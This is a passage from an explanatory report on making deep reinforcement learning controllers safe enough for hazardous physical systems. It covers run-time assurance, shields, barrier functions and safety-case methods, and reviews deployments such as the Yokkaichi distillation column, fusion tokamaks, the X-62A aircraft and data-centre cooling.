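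Programmers can limit a repair to a few lines and trace which functions those lines affect, whereas retraining a policy can change every weight and so alter the valve position in states unrelated to the reason for retraining. Koopman makes a similar objection to adding up road miles, because each software update, perhaps as often as every week, and each change in the surroundings could invalidate earlier experience. Waymo's 271 million miles may therefore be weaker evidence about the version now on the road than the total suggests.

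If a company runs the same policy on ten tanks and retrains it every three months, each version collects about 21,900 hours in service. Even with no failures, those hours support a failure rate no better than one in 7,300 hours, or about one every ten months. SIL 1, the lowest level, requires no more than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours for a function that works continuously. The company can repeat all its simulated tests overnight, but hours on the real tanks don't carry over from one version to the next. It would do better to retrain rarely, though it would then lose some of the improvement that makes a learned controller attractive.

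An engineer could keep some of the evidence by comparing the old and new policies with Amir and colleagues' verifier-based measure of disagreement. If the two tank policies never differ by more than 0.01 in valve position, the engineer could repeat the closed-loop analysis with that error included and keep much of the old argument. If they differ by 0.4 at 1.32 metres, the engineer knows where to test first. The comparison works only on networks small enough to verify, so it would help least with large policies, which depend most on testing.

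## Designs and safety arguments that do not require proving the network

Retraining causes much less trouble if the machine's safety doesn't depend on the policy. *Run-time assurance* surrounds an unverified controller with simpler parts that engineers can check by conventional means. Those parts don't depend on the policy's internals, so a larger network does not make them harder to verify, and engineers can retrain the policy and keep the same safeguards. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) describe these advantages in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* but warn that developers still need some confidence in the policy.

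At each step, the policy proposes an action. A monitor predicts where that action would take the machine and checks whether a trusted backup controller could still keep it safe from there. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule as a formula, which in words is:

action = the policy's action, if the predicted next state is in the safe set; otherwise the backup's action

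Engineers call this switching design the Simplex architecture. It has nothing to do with the simplex method that some network verifiers use.

The safe set contains only states from which the backup can avoid an accident indefinitely, so it excludes some states where nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, when no brakes can prevent the crash.

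### When the backup has to take over

Suppose a policy holds a vehicle at 20 metres a second while it approaches a stationary obstacle. The backup brakes fully, which slows the vehicle by 5 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.1 seconds. The vehicle needs

20 × 0.1 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 2 + 40 = 42 metres

to stop, so the backup must take over at least 42 metres from the obstacle. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the vehicle travels 2 metres between checks. At 45 metres the monitor predicts 43 and lets the policy continue. At 43 metres it predicts 41, so the backup takes over and the vehicle stops with 1 metre to spare. An engineer can check this on paper without knowing anything about the network.

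Imperfect sensors and brakes require a larger margin. Suppose the distance sensor can read 2 metres too long, the speed sensor can read 1 metre a second too low, and the brakes manage only 4 metres per second squared on a wet road. The monitor has to assume that all three happen together:

2 + 21 × 0.1 + 21² / (2 × 4) ≈ 59 metres

The margins lower the vehicle's permitted speed even when the road is dry. If its sensors detect obstacles 60 metres ahead, it could safely travel at 24 metres a second under the original assumptions, but at only about 20 with the margins. The backup also takes over when it doesn't need to. A policy that starts braking 50 metres from the obstacle, at 4.5 metres per second squared, would stop in time on a dry road, but the monitor would already have intervened at 59 metres.

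The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the policy. If it does so as soon as the vehicle is back in the safe set, the policy may speed up again and trigger the brakes a moment later. Hobbs and colleagues note that this rapid switching can wear out actuators and make the ride unpleasant. One remedy is to keep the backup in control until the vehicle meets a separate condition, such as having stopped.

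Some military aircraft already use run-time assurance, but with a human pilot in control instead of a learned policy. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on American F-16s in 2014. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

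Auto GCAS's designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot said a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The designers therefore measured when pilots would pull up, and set the system to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before a recovery could no longer clear the ground.

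The record of Auto GCAS does not apply directly to a neural network. The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speed, and when equipment it depends on has failed. A conscious pilot can keep the aircraft safe at those times, but a learned controller would need some other protection.

### Shields and barrier functions

A *shield* replaces a dangerous action with a safe one, using a table or program computed in advance from a model of the machine. The computation works backwards from the accident. For the solvent tank, suppose the valve takes 20 seconds to open and each state consists of the level and the valve position. The computation first marks every state above 1.4 metres as unsafe. It then marks every state from which the inflow could push the tank into a marked state whatever the valve does, and repeats this step until it finds no more such states.

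If the valve is shut when the inflow is at its maximum of 10 litres a second, the level rises by almost 9 centimetres before the opening valve can stop it. The program therefore marks every state in which the valve is shut and the level is above about 1.31 metres. If the valve is fully open, the program marks no state below 1.4 metres. In each unmarked state, the shield allows any command that cannot lead to a marked state, so it restricts the policy only as much as the model requires.

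*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) tested shields on two simulated navigation tasks, with more than 250 policies trained for each. In the simpler task, the five best policies reached their targets in 91–97% of trials and had no collisions in 100 random trials. A verifier nevertheless found unsafe inputs for all five. In further runs, collision rates were 0.2–0.6% without a shield and 0% with one.

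The shield changed only 5–11% of the actions, but it had to check all of them, so the computation took 31 to 40 times as long. A small policy that chooses an action in a tenth of a millisecond would take up to 4 milliseconds with the shield. That would be fine for a tank, but too slow for a machine that needs a thousand decisions a second.

Corsi and colleagues reduced the computing time by proving the policy safe in parts of the input space and switching the shield off there. In the first task, the computation then took 13 to 22 times as long as without a shield, after about two hours of proof per policy. In the second task, where a robot finds its way without a map, the slowdown fell from a factor of about 4.5 to between 1.5 and 3.6, but the researchers used sampling instead of a formal proof, so the guarantee is only probabilistic. The faster method also requires verifying the network,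 whereas a shield that checks every action does not.

A *control barrier function* corrects the policy gradually. It resembles the barrier certificates used in proofs, but it restricts the next action instead of proving something about a finished policy. For the vehicle, let *d* be the distance to the obstacle and *v* the speed. Leaving out the delay, the distance to spare after a full stop is

*h* = *d* − *v*² / 10

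The vehicle is safe as long as *h* stays at or above zero. The designer requires that *h* shrink no faster than γ*h*, where γ is a chosen rate. Working out how *h* changes when the vehicle brakes at *b* gives

*b* ≥ 5 × (1 − γ*h* / *v*)

At each step, a small optimisation finds the action closest to the policy's that meets this condition. With γ at 1 per second and a speed of 20 metres a second, the vehicle needs no braking at 60 metres, at least 2.5 metres per second squared at 50 metres, and the full 5 at 40 metres. The braking builds up smoothly, but it starts much earlier than with the Simplex switch. Raising γ to 4 delays the start to 45 metres, and the braking then builds up more sharply. Hobbs and colleagues point out that such filters avoid abrupt switching but are more complex and usually need more computing on board.

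### Learned policies that work with trusted controllers

Another approach lets the policy choose only among controllers that engineers have already certified. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) builds a library of 81 conventional controllers for a simulated drone, and a policy picks one every tenth of a second.

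A system that switches between controllers can become unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. Tsai and colleagues ruled this out for a drone by finding one Lyapunov function that works for every controller in its library. The function measures how far the drone has strayed from its planned motion, and no controller can push its value past a fixed limit. The guarantee therefore holds for any sequence of controllers, including the random choices a policy makes during training, and needs no monitor.

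The policy reduced the average hover error from 13.3 to 10.9 millimetres, or 18%, compared with a typical controller from the library. But in a wind of 2 metres a second, that fixed controller reached the target on time in every run, while the policy did so in 82%. Restricting the policy to certified choices also limits how much it can improve, and an engineer might reduce the error by a few millimetres just by tuning the fixed controller better.

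The certificate covers only the ideal model of the drone. With sensor readings delayed by 60 milliseconds, the policy stayed safe in every run, but at 100 milliseconds every controller failed. A second policy, which used a library without a common certificate, stayed safe in 2% of runs at 60 milliseconds. That library also contained more aggressive controllers, which tend to perform worse under delay, so the missing certificate may not explain the whole difference.

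Sayyed and Sinha (2026), in *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control*, gave the policy more freedom. Their policy moves the control surfaces of a simulated F-18 to recover it from a spin, and a sliding-mode controller corrects it. Sliding-mode control picks a combination of the error and its rate of change that would bring the error to zero, then pushes the aircraft hard towards that combination. The total command is

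*u* = *u*(policy) + ζ · *u*(sliding mode)

Here ζ is 1 if the angle of attack, sideslip or bank angle is more than about 3 degrees off target, and 0 otherwise. The policy therefore flies alone when the errors are small.

The combined controller recovered from the spin about as fast as the policy alone, and 8 to 10 seconds faster than sliding-mode control alone. It also moved the control surfaces more smoothly than the policy did. In most of 1,000 runs from random starting conditions, the angle of attack ended within half a degree of its target. These runs did not vary the aerodynamic model, the results come from a single training run, and nobody has flown the controller.

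The mathematical guarantee does not apply while the policy alone controls the aircraft. It requires ζ times a fixed correction strength to exceed the largest possible policy error plus the largest disturbance, which is impossible when ζ is 0. Safety then depends on the sliding-mode controller recovering the aircraft once the error passes 3 degrees. The proof also assumes a limit on the policy's error, and Sayyed and Sinha chose the switching point based on what they observed in simulation.

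### What extra caution costs

In factories, the main drawback of a cautious safeguard is lost production. In a project for Hitachi, Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS) trained a policy to move a workpiece with a simulated robot arm while a person entered the workspace. *Architectural Mitigation of Control AI Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration* (Kreutz, Beck and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for listing what could go wrong with such a policy and adding a safeguard for each risk. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production*, these safeguards form an "envelope" around the policy, following the architectural advice in TR 5469.

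Across 10,000 simulated scenarios, each safeguard increased the share that ended safely, and all of them together worked better than any one alone. The envelope sometimes stopped the robot when the policy would have finished safely by itself. Fraunhofer IKS considers the lost productivity acceptable but doesn't report how much was lost or what share of scenarios ended safely. A factory would need both figures, because a safeguard can raise the safety rate just by stopping the robot more often.

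*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) measures a similar trade-off for the throttle of a simulated F-16. The shield predicts the airspeed a few steps ahead, adds a margin based on past prediction errors, and adjusts the throttle if the aircraft might miss its target speed. In the hardest test, with a different aerodynamic model, noise, delays and a sudden change of target, the shielded policy met the requirement in 19 of 20 runs, compared with 12 of 20 for the policy alone. Under normal conditions, the shield increased the time to settle at a new speed from 2.3 to 6.3 seconds.

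The shield's margin contained the next airspeed only about 70% of the time, which is far less assurance than a safety function needs. The requirement also concerned accurate speed control, and missing it would not necessarily endanger the aircraft.

### Where the backup is not enough

All these designs depend on the safeguard acting in time, and for some machines no simple action is safe. For a fixed-wing aircraft, Hobbs and colleagues suggest a backup that circles it in clear airspace. A spacecraft can move to an orbit that avoids other objects. A chemical reactor may be harder to protect, because the material inside can keep reacting and releasing heat after the feed is shut off. Its backup must take over while the cooling can still remove the heat fast enough, then keep the cooling running, perhaps for hours.

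Run-time assurance depends on a trusted backup controller, which limits it most where DRL has most to offer. When no conventional controller can handle every state the policy might reach, as in some aircraft spins, there is no trusted backup. A company that does have such a controller may see little reason to add the policy. The design works best between these extremes, where a simple controller is safe but wasteful and the policy saves energy or time.

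The backup can also fail. If it fails once in 1,000 takeovers and a poor policy triggers ten a day, the machine will have an accident about every 100 days. This is one reason developers still need some confidence in the policy.

The monitor can fail if its model or its sensor data is wrong. If its designers assumed dry-road braking and the road is wet, the vehicle that starts to brake 42 metres from the obstacle still hits it at about 9 metres a second, or 32 kilometres an hour. If the distance sensor is stuck at 80 metres, the monitor will never intervene. Auto GCAS checks its own inputs because faulty navigation data could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

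*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most of this work protects the vehicle from immediate dangers without checking whether it can still complete its route within its remaining budget. For example, a delivery drone that detours around a building to avoid a collision could use up the battery power it needs to land.

### Written safety arguments

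Whichever design engineers choose, they have to convince an assessor that it is safe enough. A *safety case* is a structured argument for this, with evidence for each claim. The University of York's AMLAS method guides developers through such an argument for supervised learning, and Imrie and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. It has six stages:

1. Define the system, its surroundings and the safety requirements for the learned component.
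2. Turn those into requirements that the developers can train and test against.
3. Write plans for training, internal testing and independent verification.
4. Train candidate policies and choose the best one.
5. Have a separate team verify it.
6. Install the policy in the full system, test it there and record its failures.

Each stage ends with a written argument and evidence, and developers return to an earlier stage after a failure. The policy for the delivery vehicle described earlier failed in stage 5. Imrie and colleagues recommend going back to stage 3, so the vehicle never reached stage 6. A shield would have been one possible remedy for a failure in stage 6.

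In this example, AMLAS-RL did more than organise existing evidence, because the separate team's tests exposed the failure. But it doesn't specify how strong each piece of evidence has to be. The verification team also ran 5,000 trials to build a simplified probability model, which put the success rate at 60.4%, just above the required 60%. With that many trials, chance alone could move the estimate by more than a percentage point. If 60.4% were the true rate, the team would need roughly 40,000 trials to show with 95% confidence that it was above 60%.

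The model's agreement with the ordinary tests adds little evidence, because both came from the same simulator with random starting positions. Imrie and colleagues say the simulator captures the vehicle's task perfectly, which is possible only because the vehicle is itself simulated. They plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot, where they will also need evidence about how the simulator differs from reality.

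A well-organised safety argument can also contain a simple mistake. The published formulas for the probability model swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. As written, they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of its missions and reach the goal in no more than 10%. The reported results suggest the calculation itself used the right codes, but an assessor who only checked that every stage produced its documents would miss the error in the formulas.

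Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024), in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*, go further than AMLAS-RL in specifying what an applicant must show. The three researchers at TU Delft in the Netherlands propose four levels, based on how much harm a failure could do and how much authority the policy has. A policy must also meet the requirements of every level below its own. The table shows part of their scheme:

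| Level and worst effect | Training environment | Actions | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, minor | Applicant declares it a fair representation | No forbidden actions in the most common states | Applicant declares that existing functions still work |
| C, major | Proven to have a good degree of similarity | Also checked over sequences of actions | Extensive robustness tests |
| B, hazardous | Proven similar, with the main uncertainties tested | Also no temporary "bad" states | New certification |
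| A, catastrophic | Real but safe, or a high-fidelity simulator, with all uncertainties tested | Also safeguards against undesirable actions | New certification after any change |

Because nobody can fully explain or predict a DRL policy, the guidelines restrict it at levels A and B to combinations of states and actions that the applicant has already tested. This might be possible for the solvent tank. If the controller rounds each of its three inputs to one of 1,000 values, there are a billion combinations, and a computer that checks a million a second would finish in about 17 minutes. With ten inputs there would be 10³⁰ combinations, far too many to test. Even for the tank, the applicant would also have to analyse sequences of actions.

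The guidelines use terms such as "fair representation" and "high level of fidelity" but don't specify how closely a simulator must match the aircraft or how to measure the difference. This leaves the hardest decisions to the assessor. Ribeiro and colleagues described their proposal as an initial framework and had not yet applied it to a real system. They planned to try it on applications in the final stage of development, partly to find out which requirements are difficult to meet.

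The TU Delft guidelines also give less credit for a backup than Adelard does, which would let most of the safety case rest on the surrounding system. Under the guidelines, a level A applicant with a fully verified backup would still have to identify and test every range of uncertainty in the policy's environment.

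## What working installations and flight trials show

One of the longest-running reinforcement learning controllers in a hazardous plant is in Yokkaichi, Japan. Since 2022 it has set two valves on a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a flammable gas used to make synthetic rubber. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, supplied the policy. The chemical company JSR owned the plant during the first trial, before it became part of ENEOS Materials in April 2022.

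### Two valves at a rubber plant

The column separates butadiene from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Operators wanted to keep its liquid level steady and to heat it with as much waste heat as possible, because steam had to supply the rest. Rain or snow could cool the column suddenly and upset both aims. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a set of interviews at the plant, staff say they had tried and failed to automate the valves with conventional and advanced process control (a group of methods that includes MPC). Operators therefore adjusted both valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

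The project went ahead partly because this job is difficult. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article produced with Yokogawa's support, reports a talk that Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, gave at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference. The team looked for a process that needed frequent manual work, had useful data and offered a clear gain in energy or quality. Sakura said the team did not want to replace PID or advanced control where they already worked well.

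Yokogawa (2022) describes how the project moved from a simulator to the real column between August 2020 and February 2022. Engineers trained the policy on a simulated plant, then compared its choices with past operating records, including those of problems. They ran the policy on live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. For six months, operators read the policy's proposed valve settings and typed in the ones they accepted.

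Those six months were a stronger test than shadow operation, because the policy's choices affected the column. But operators could reject any proposal they distrusted, so the column never reached the states rejected proposals would have led to.

On 17 January 2022 the policy took direct control. It ran for 35 days without a manual takeover, and all products met their specifications. Operators would have adjusted the valves by hand about 3,360 times in that period.

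Fixed rules limited what the policy could command. The plant's alarms, interlocks (devices that block an action unless certain conditions hold) and emergency shutdown equipment stayed in service, and operators could stop the policy and return to ordinary control.

During the trial, some operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could switch the policy off, because it was moving the valves in ways they had never considered. The colleague says they are comfortable with it now. Still, the calls suggest a weakness in relying on a person to take over, because an operator will find it hard to recognise a policy's bad decisions if its good ones also look strange.

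JSR did its own safety assessment of the controller. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry subsidised the trial under an industrial safety programme, but Yokogawa mentions no approval by a regulator or independent certifier in its account. The project's leaders included a manager from each company who had served on a committee that wrote guidelines for the ministry on evaluating the reliability of AI in plant safety.

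### What four years on one column can support

The policy went back into service after a maintenance shutdown, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it stayed stable through seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C and used 40% less steam than operators had previously used to maintain the liquid level manually. The 40% does not refer to the whole plant's steam consumption. A conventional controller might have achieved part of the saving, but nobody had got one to work.

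By the time of Sakura's talk, the policy had run for more than four years without model-related problems. Four years is about 35,000 hours, ignoring shutdowns. By the 3/*p* rule for clean runs, that supports a failure rate below about one in 12,000 hours. The column would have to run for about 34 years without a failure to support even SIL 1. ENEOS Materials doesn't need that evidence because it doesn't use the policy as a safety function.

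Even the total of 12,000 hours rests on the assumption that one policy ran throughout. Yokogawa said in its 2023 announcement that the same control model could remain in use after the plant was modified during the shutdown. But according to the interviews, a new version, changed in light of how the first behaved, began operating after the shutdown, in April 2022. Both accounts could be true if they refer to different shutdowns, but this isn't clear from either. A safety assessor would need to know which version the hours belong to.

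In the interviews, staff were also optimistic about later changes. They rated the current policy's reliability at "100%" and were building another that was meant to hold the level within about 2% of its target instead of 5%. They said they could go straight back to the old policy if the new one didn't work. That plan is reasonable for a column with working interlocks, but it would not be enough for an aircraft, where the first failure of a new version could cause a crash.

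### Why Yokkaichi is weaker evidence about deep networks

Yokogawa developed its algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Like DRL, it learns by trial and error in a simulator, but it uses kernel methods instead of a deep neural network.

A kernel measures how similar two states are. The algorithm keeps a set of sample states *s*₁, *s*₂, … and rates each action *a* in a new state *s* by adding up contributions from the samples. With a common choice, the Gaussian kernel, the rating is

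*P*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *w*ᵢ(*a*) · exp(−‖*s* − *s*ᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖*s* − *s*ᵢ‖ is the distance between the two states, σ determines how quickly similarity fades, and training sets the weights *w*. Take the solvent tank, with level as the only input and σ at 0.05 metres. A sample at 1 metre counts with a factor of 0.61 when the level is 1.05 metres, but only 0.0003 when it is 1.2 metres. Far from all the samples, every action gets a rating close to zero, which at least gives engineers a sign that the policy is in unfamiliar territory. A ReLU network has no such built-in sign and simply extends its nearest flat piece.

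"Dynamic policy programming" is a training rule that discourages large changes from one version of the policy to the next, which keeps learning stable when data are scarce. "Factorial" means that the algorithm splits up the choice of actions. Ten valves with five possible movements each have about 9.8 million combinations, but an algorithm that can treat the valves separately has only 50 movements to rate.

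The published research supports this description. In *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020) tested a close relative of FKDPP that approximates the kernel to save computation. In a commercial simulator of a chemical plant, it learned a stable policy without being given a model and performed comparably to advanced model-based control. Lawrence and colleagues discuss the same algorithm in their survey before turning to deep reinforcement learning, which they treat as a later development.

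Yokogawa also presents the difference as an advantage. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025), written by staff of Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, argues that deep Q-networks, a standard DRL method, need too many trials and depend too heavily on their training data for process control. It reports that FKDPP learned to control simulated distillation in about 30 trials. But its diagram of Yokogawa's newer service includes deep learning, apparently to build a simulator from two years of plant records. If so, a deep network helps to train the policy but doesn't set the valves. The simulator could still be inaccurate for any condition absent from those records, and the policy could then learn the wrong response.

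Yokkaichi is therefore direct evidence about reinforcement learning, but only indirect evidence about DRL. Many of the verification problems are the same for both, since nobody can trace FKDPP's trained weights to requirements either. The safety argument at Yokkaichi depends on the limits, the interlocks and the operators, which would work equally well around a deep network. But a deep network would need far more training trials and a better simulator. For a controller outside the safety system, those training needs may matter more than proof.

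### From one column to a standard function

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several FKDPP policies jointly control the removal of acid gases, in which a liquid containing amines absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. Hydrogen sulphide is highly poisonous, so controlling the unit well matters for safety as well as efficiency. Yokogawa trained the policies in a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to its CENTUM VP control system so that the plant's existing safety functions would still protect it.

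In the initial results, amine and steam use fell by 10–15%, electricity use fell by around 5%, and there were far fewer manual interventions. Yokogawa's chief executive said that the results had "already exceeded expectations", although the detailed evaluation was still under way. The announcement doesn't give the length of the run or name anyone outside the two companies who approved it.

FKDPP has also been tried where mistakes do less harm. The International Society of Automation (ISA) describes its use at a Japanese semiconductor plant and notes that many potential users want to see such a system working elsewhere before they buy one. In Chemical Processing's podcast *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), Yokogawa consultant Karthik Gopalakrishnan describes a trial at a craft brewery that shortened fermentation from 336 hours to 240.

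Gopalakrishnan agrees that chemical companies are hesitant and says they have good reason, since they must run their plants safely and without interruption. Many began with software that only gives advice. He expects a typical FKDPP project to take one to two years because the developers have to test and validate the policy thoroughly, though the modelling can go faster. Donepudi and colleagues criticise advanced process control for taking seven to eight months to install. Even if thirty learning trials are quick, the whole FKDPP project seems to take longer than the conventional method, at least partly because of validation.

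The German chemical company Evonik uses its AI only to advise operators. It reported in November 2026 that its Oxeno business had trained models on more than a million simulated operating scenarios and was using them at plants in Marl and Antwerp. One of the plants' products, 1-butene, is about as difficult to separate as butadiene. The models recommend settings on a dashboard, and the operator decides whether to use them. Steam use per tonne fell by around 6% in the first applications, which gives plant managers a way to save energy without giving the models control of the valves. As far as Evonik's description shows, the system does not use reinforcement learning, and the 6% saving has a different baseline from the 40% at Yokkaichi.

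Yokogawa took the biggest commercial step on 19 November 2026, when it began selling version R7.02 of CENTUM with AI functions included as standard. The title of its Japanese press release, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), uses "supports" for AI control and "carries" for AI estimation. The estimation function uses temperatures, pressures and flows to estimate quantities that are hard to measure, such as a product's concentration.

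Earlier FKDPP policies ran on a separate computer that exchanged data with the control system. According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a news summary written by AI, R7.02 puts an "AI control block" inside the field control station, which also runs the plant's PID loops. Operators watch it on their usual screens, as they do a PID loop.

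This removes some of the integration work, and similar packaging helped MPC spread. But the block has to run a model that FKDPP has trained, so a customer still needs a simulator, a reward and months of checks for each process. An engineer would also want evidence that a fault in the block cannot delay the PID loops in the same unit. Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, but it is unclear how many customers will turn on the new function. The ENEOS Materials case suggests that expansion can be slow. JSR said in 2022 that it would expand the operations under AI control, yet Sakura's talk four years later was still about one tower.

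### Fusion experiments, where a failed run costs little

Deep networks have directly controlled some machines that operate under extreme conditions, but only briefly. One is the tokamak, which uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from its atoms. The plasma can become unstable within milliseconds, too quickly for a human operator to correct.

*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a policy trained to control the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. The policy read the magnetic sensors and set the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. It trained entirely in a simulator, with rewards and stopping rules that kept it away from conditions the simulator was known to represent badly. On the real machine, a conventional controller started the plasma and then handed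 over to the policy, which held several difficult plasma shapes and kept two separate plasmas in the vessel at once.

In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (2024), Seo, Kim and colleagues describe using DRL at the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego to prevent tearing instabilities, in which the magnetic field lines break and reconnect and the plasma loses heat. Their simulator was a neural network trained on past DIII-D experiments, which could forecast an instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead. The policy adjusted the heating beams and the shape of the plasma to keep the pressure high and the predicted risk below a limit. The policy therefore depended on a second learned model to detect danger, whereas the interlocks at Yokkaichi measure it directly.

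A newer framework at DIII-D adds a conventional check after the learned components. Hale (2026), in *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion*, describes PACMAN, software from Princeton University and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. It works in four stages:

1. It collects the sensor readings and checks them for errors.
2. Learned models predict what the plasma is about to do.
3. Controllers turn the predictions into commands.
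4. An output stage resolves conflicts between the commands and enforces strict limits that protect the hardware.

The whole cycle takes about 20 milliseconds. One model forecasts a tearing instability about 200 milliseconds ahead, which leaves time for roughly ten cycles.

The researchers tested PACMAN in five experiments. In one, a policy trained by reinforcement learning fully controlled the heating systems. The other four predicted bursts of energy at the plasma's edge, controlled waves driven by fast particles, adjusted density and rotation, and predicted and prevented a tearing instability. Hale does not describe these four as reinforcement learning, so they are evidence that learned models can work at this speed, but not that policies trained by reinforcement learning can.

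Installing the first model on the DIII-D tokamak took months, and the second took a couple of days. Andy Rothstein, one of the developers, says a team could install a model one week and a retrained version the next. He calls DIII-D "first and foremost a research machine" and says things there sometimes don't work out as expected. Installing a retrained model every week would be nearly impossible under the rules for aviation or nuclear power.

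Researchers can work this way because a tokamak experiment lasts only seconds. If the policy loses control of the plasma, the team examines the data and tries again, usually the same day. DIII-D and TCV are built to survive many such losses, nobody stands beside the machine during a pulse, and neither machine supplies electricity to customers.

A fusion power plant would have to hold its plasma for hours or longer. The plasma would contain far more energy than in today's experiments, so a sudden loss could damage the vessel wall and shut the plant down for months. The operator would need to know how often such losses occur. If the plant could tolerate one a year, the 3/*p* rule would require about three years of continuous operation without a loss to show that the policy meets this target. A few hundred successful pulses of a few seconds each add up to less than an hour.

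### Aircraft with safety pilots, and two short trials in orbit

The X-62A is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force has modified so that experimental software can fly it. Software agents, some trained by reinforcement learning, began flying it in December 2022 under a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In September 2023 the aircraft practised close-range air combat against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. DARPA announced the tests in April 2024.

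Safety pilots were aboard the X-62A throughout and could switch the agents off, but DARPA said they did not have to during the dogfights. The Air Force's own test organisation approved the flights for a single aircraft, with trained crews in restricted airspace. That approval is not equivalent to the certification a civil aircraft needs.

The programme had made 21 test flights by September 2023. Even if all of them had been flawless, they would only support a claim that the failure rate is below about one in seven flights. The developers also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the campaign, so the flights did not all test the same system. Because the aircraft had a pilot and a conventional flight control system, the team could try new software within days without first proving it safe.

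A safety pilot helps only if there is time to react. A pilot may have several seconds to recover from a poor manoeuvre at altitude, but much less in a close-range dogfight, so rules on the distance between aircraft matter as much as the switch that disengages the controller. An airline would gain little from a learned controller that needs a test pilot watching it on every flight.

The trials in space carried less risk to people. On 27 May 2025 the US Naval Research Laboratory used a DRL policy to steer Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres wide that moves inside the International Space Station by blowing air. Astrobee is slow and light, so a steering error would probably cause only a harmless bump. The laboratory had trained the policy in simulation, varying the target positions and the robot's distribution of mass. Its researchers described the test as the first use of reinforcement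 learning to control a free-flying robot in space.

On 30 October 2025 the University of Würzburg tested a DRL policy on InnoCube, a nanosatellite in orbit. During a nine-minute window, the policy turned the satellite to a commanded orientation by changing the speed of its reaction wheels, small flywheels that make the satellite rotate the other way. The policy had trained in a simulator on the ground and worked on the real hardware without further training, which is encouraging evidence that the simulator gap can be bridged. The test provides little evidence of how reliable the policy would be over years of radiation, worn bearings and faulty sensors.

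### Cooling systems: slow adoption without much danger

Cooling a large building or a data centre is a useful low-hazard comparison. A mistake usually wastes energy or makes a room too warm, so the difficulty of verification should not have slowed adoption there much.

In 2018 Google described an early success, an AI system that controlled cooling in its data centres directly. Similar software had only made recommendations for the previous two years. The system used neural networks to predict the effects of possible actions and chose the best one within safety limits. This is closer to model predictive control (MPC) with a learned model than to learning by trial and error. Operators could take back control at any time.

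Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested reinforcement learning at two commercial sites with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building systems. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, they report energy savings of about 9% and 13%. They describe how hard it was to learn from existing records and keep within operating limits. Measuring whether the policy had saved energy was also hard, because the weather and the number of people in a building constantly change.

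Adoption was slow even so. Wang and Hong reviewed the research in *Reinforcement learning for building controls* (2020) and found that the method was still at the research stage, with few applications in real buildings. One barrier they named was that the controllers are not secure and robust enough, which is the only one of their three that has much to do with verification. The other two were that training takes too much time and data, and that a policy trained for one building does not transfer well to another.

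The savings may also be too small for most owners. If a policy cut cooling costs by 10%, an owner who spends $50,000 a year on cooling would save $5,000, enough to pay for only a few days or weeks of an engineer's time. The same cut would save $500,000 at a data centre with a $5 million cooling bill. This may be why a company like Google tried the technology long before the owner of an ordinary office block would.

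Verification could still be a major cause of slow adoption elsewhere, despite the cooling example. A refinery would face the same obstacles as cooling and would also have to pay for safety evidence.

### Where the deep networks are

The installations and trials differ most in how long a policy stayed in control and whether a deep network chose the actions:

| Installation | Deep network in control? | What limited the harm from a mistake | Published time in control |
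|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi distillation column | No, kernel method | Fixed limits, interlocks, operators | More than four years |
| Fadhili gas plant | No, kernel method | Existing plant safety functions | None given |
| TCV tokamak | Yes | Short pulses on a research machine | Seconds at a time |
| DIII-D tokamak, 2024 | Yes | Short pulses on a research machine | Seconds at a time |
| X-62A aircraft | Yes, for some agents | Safety pilots, restricted airspace | 21 flights, with software changes |
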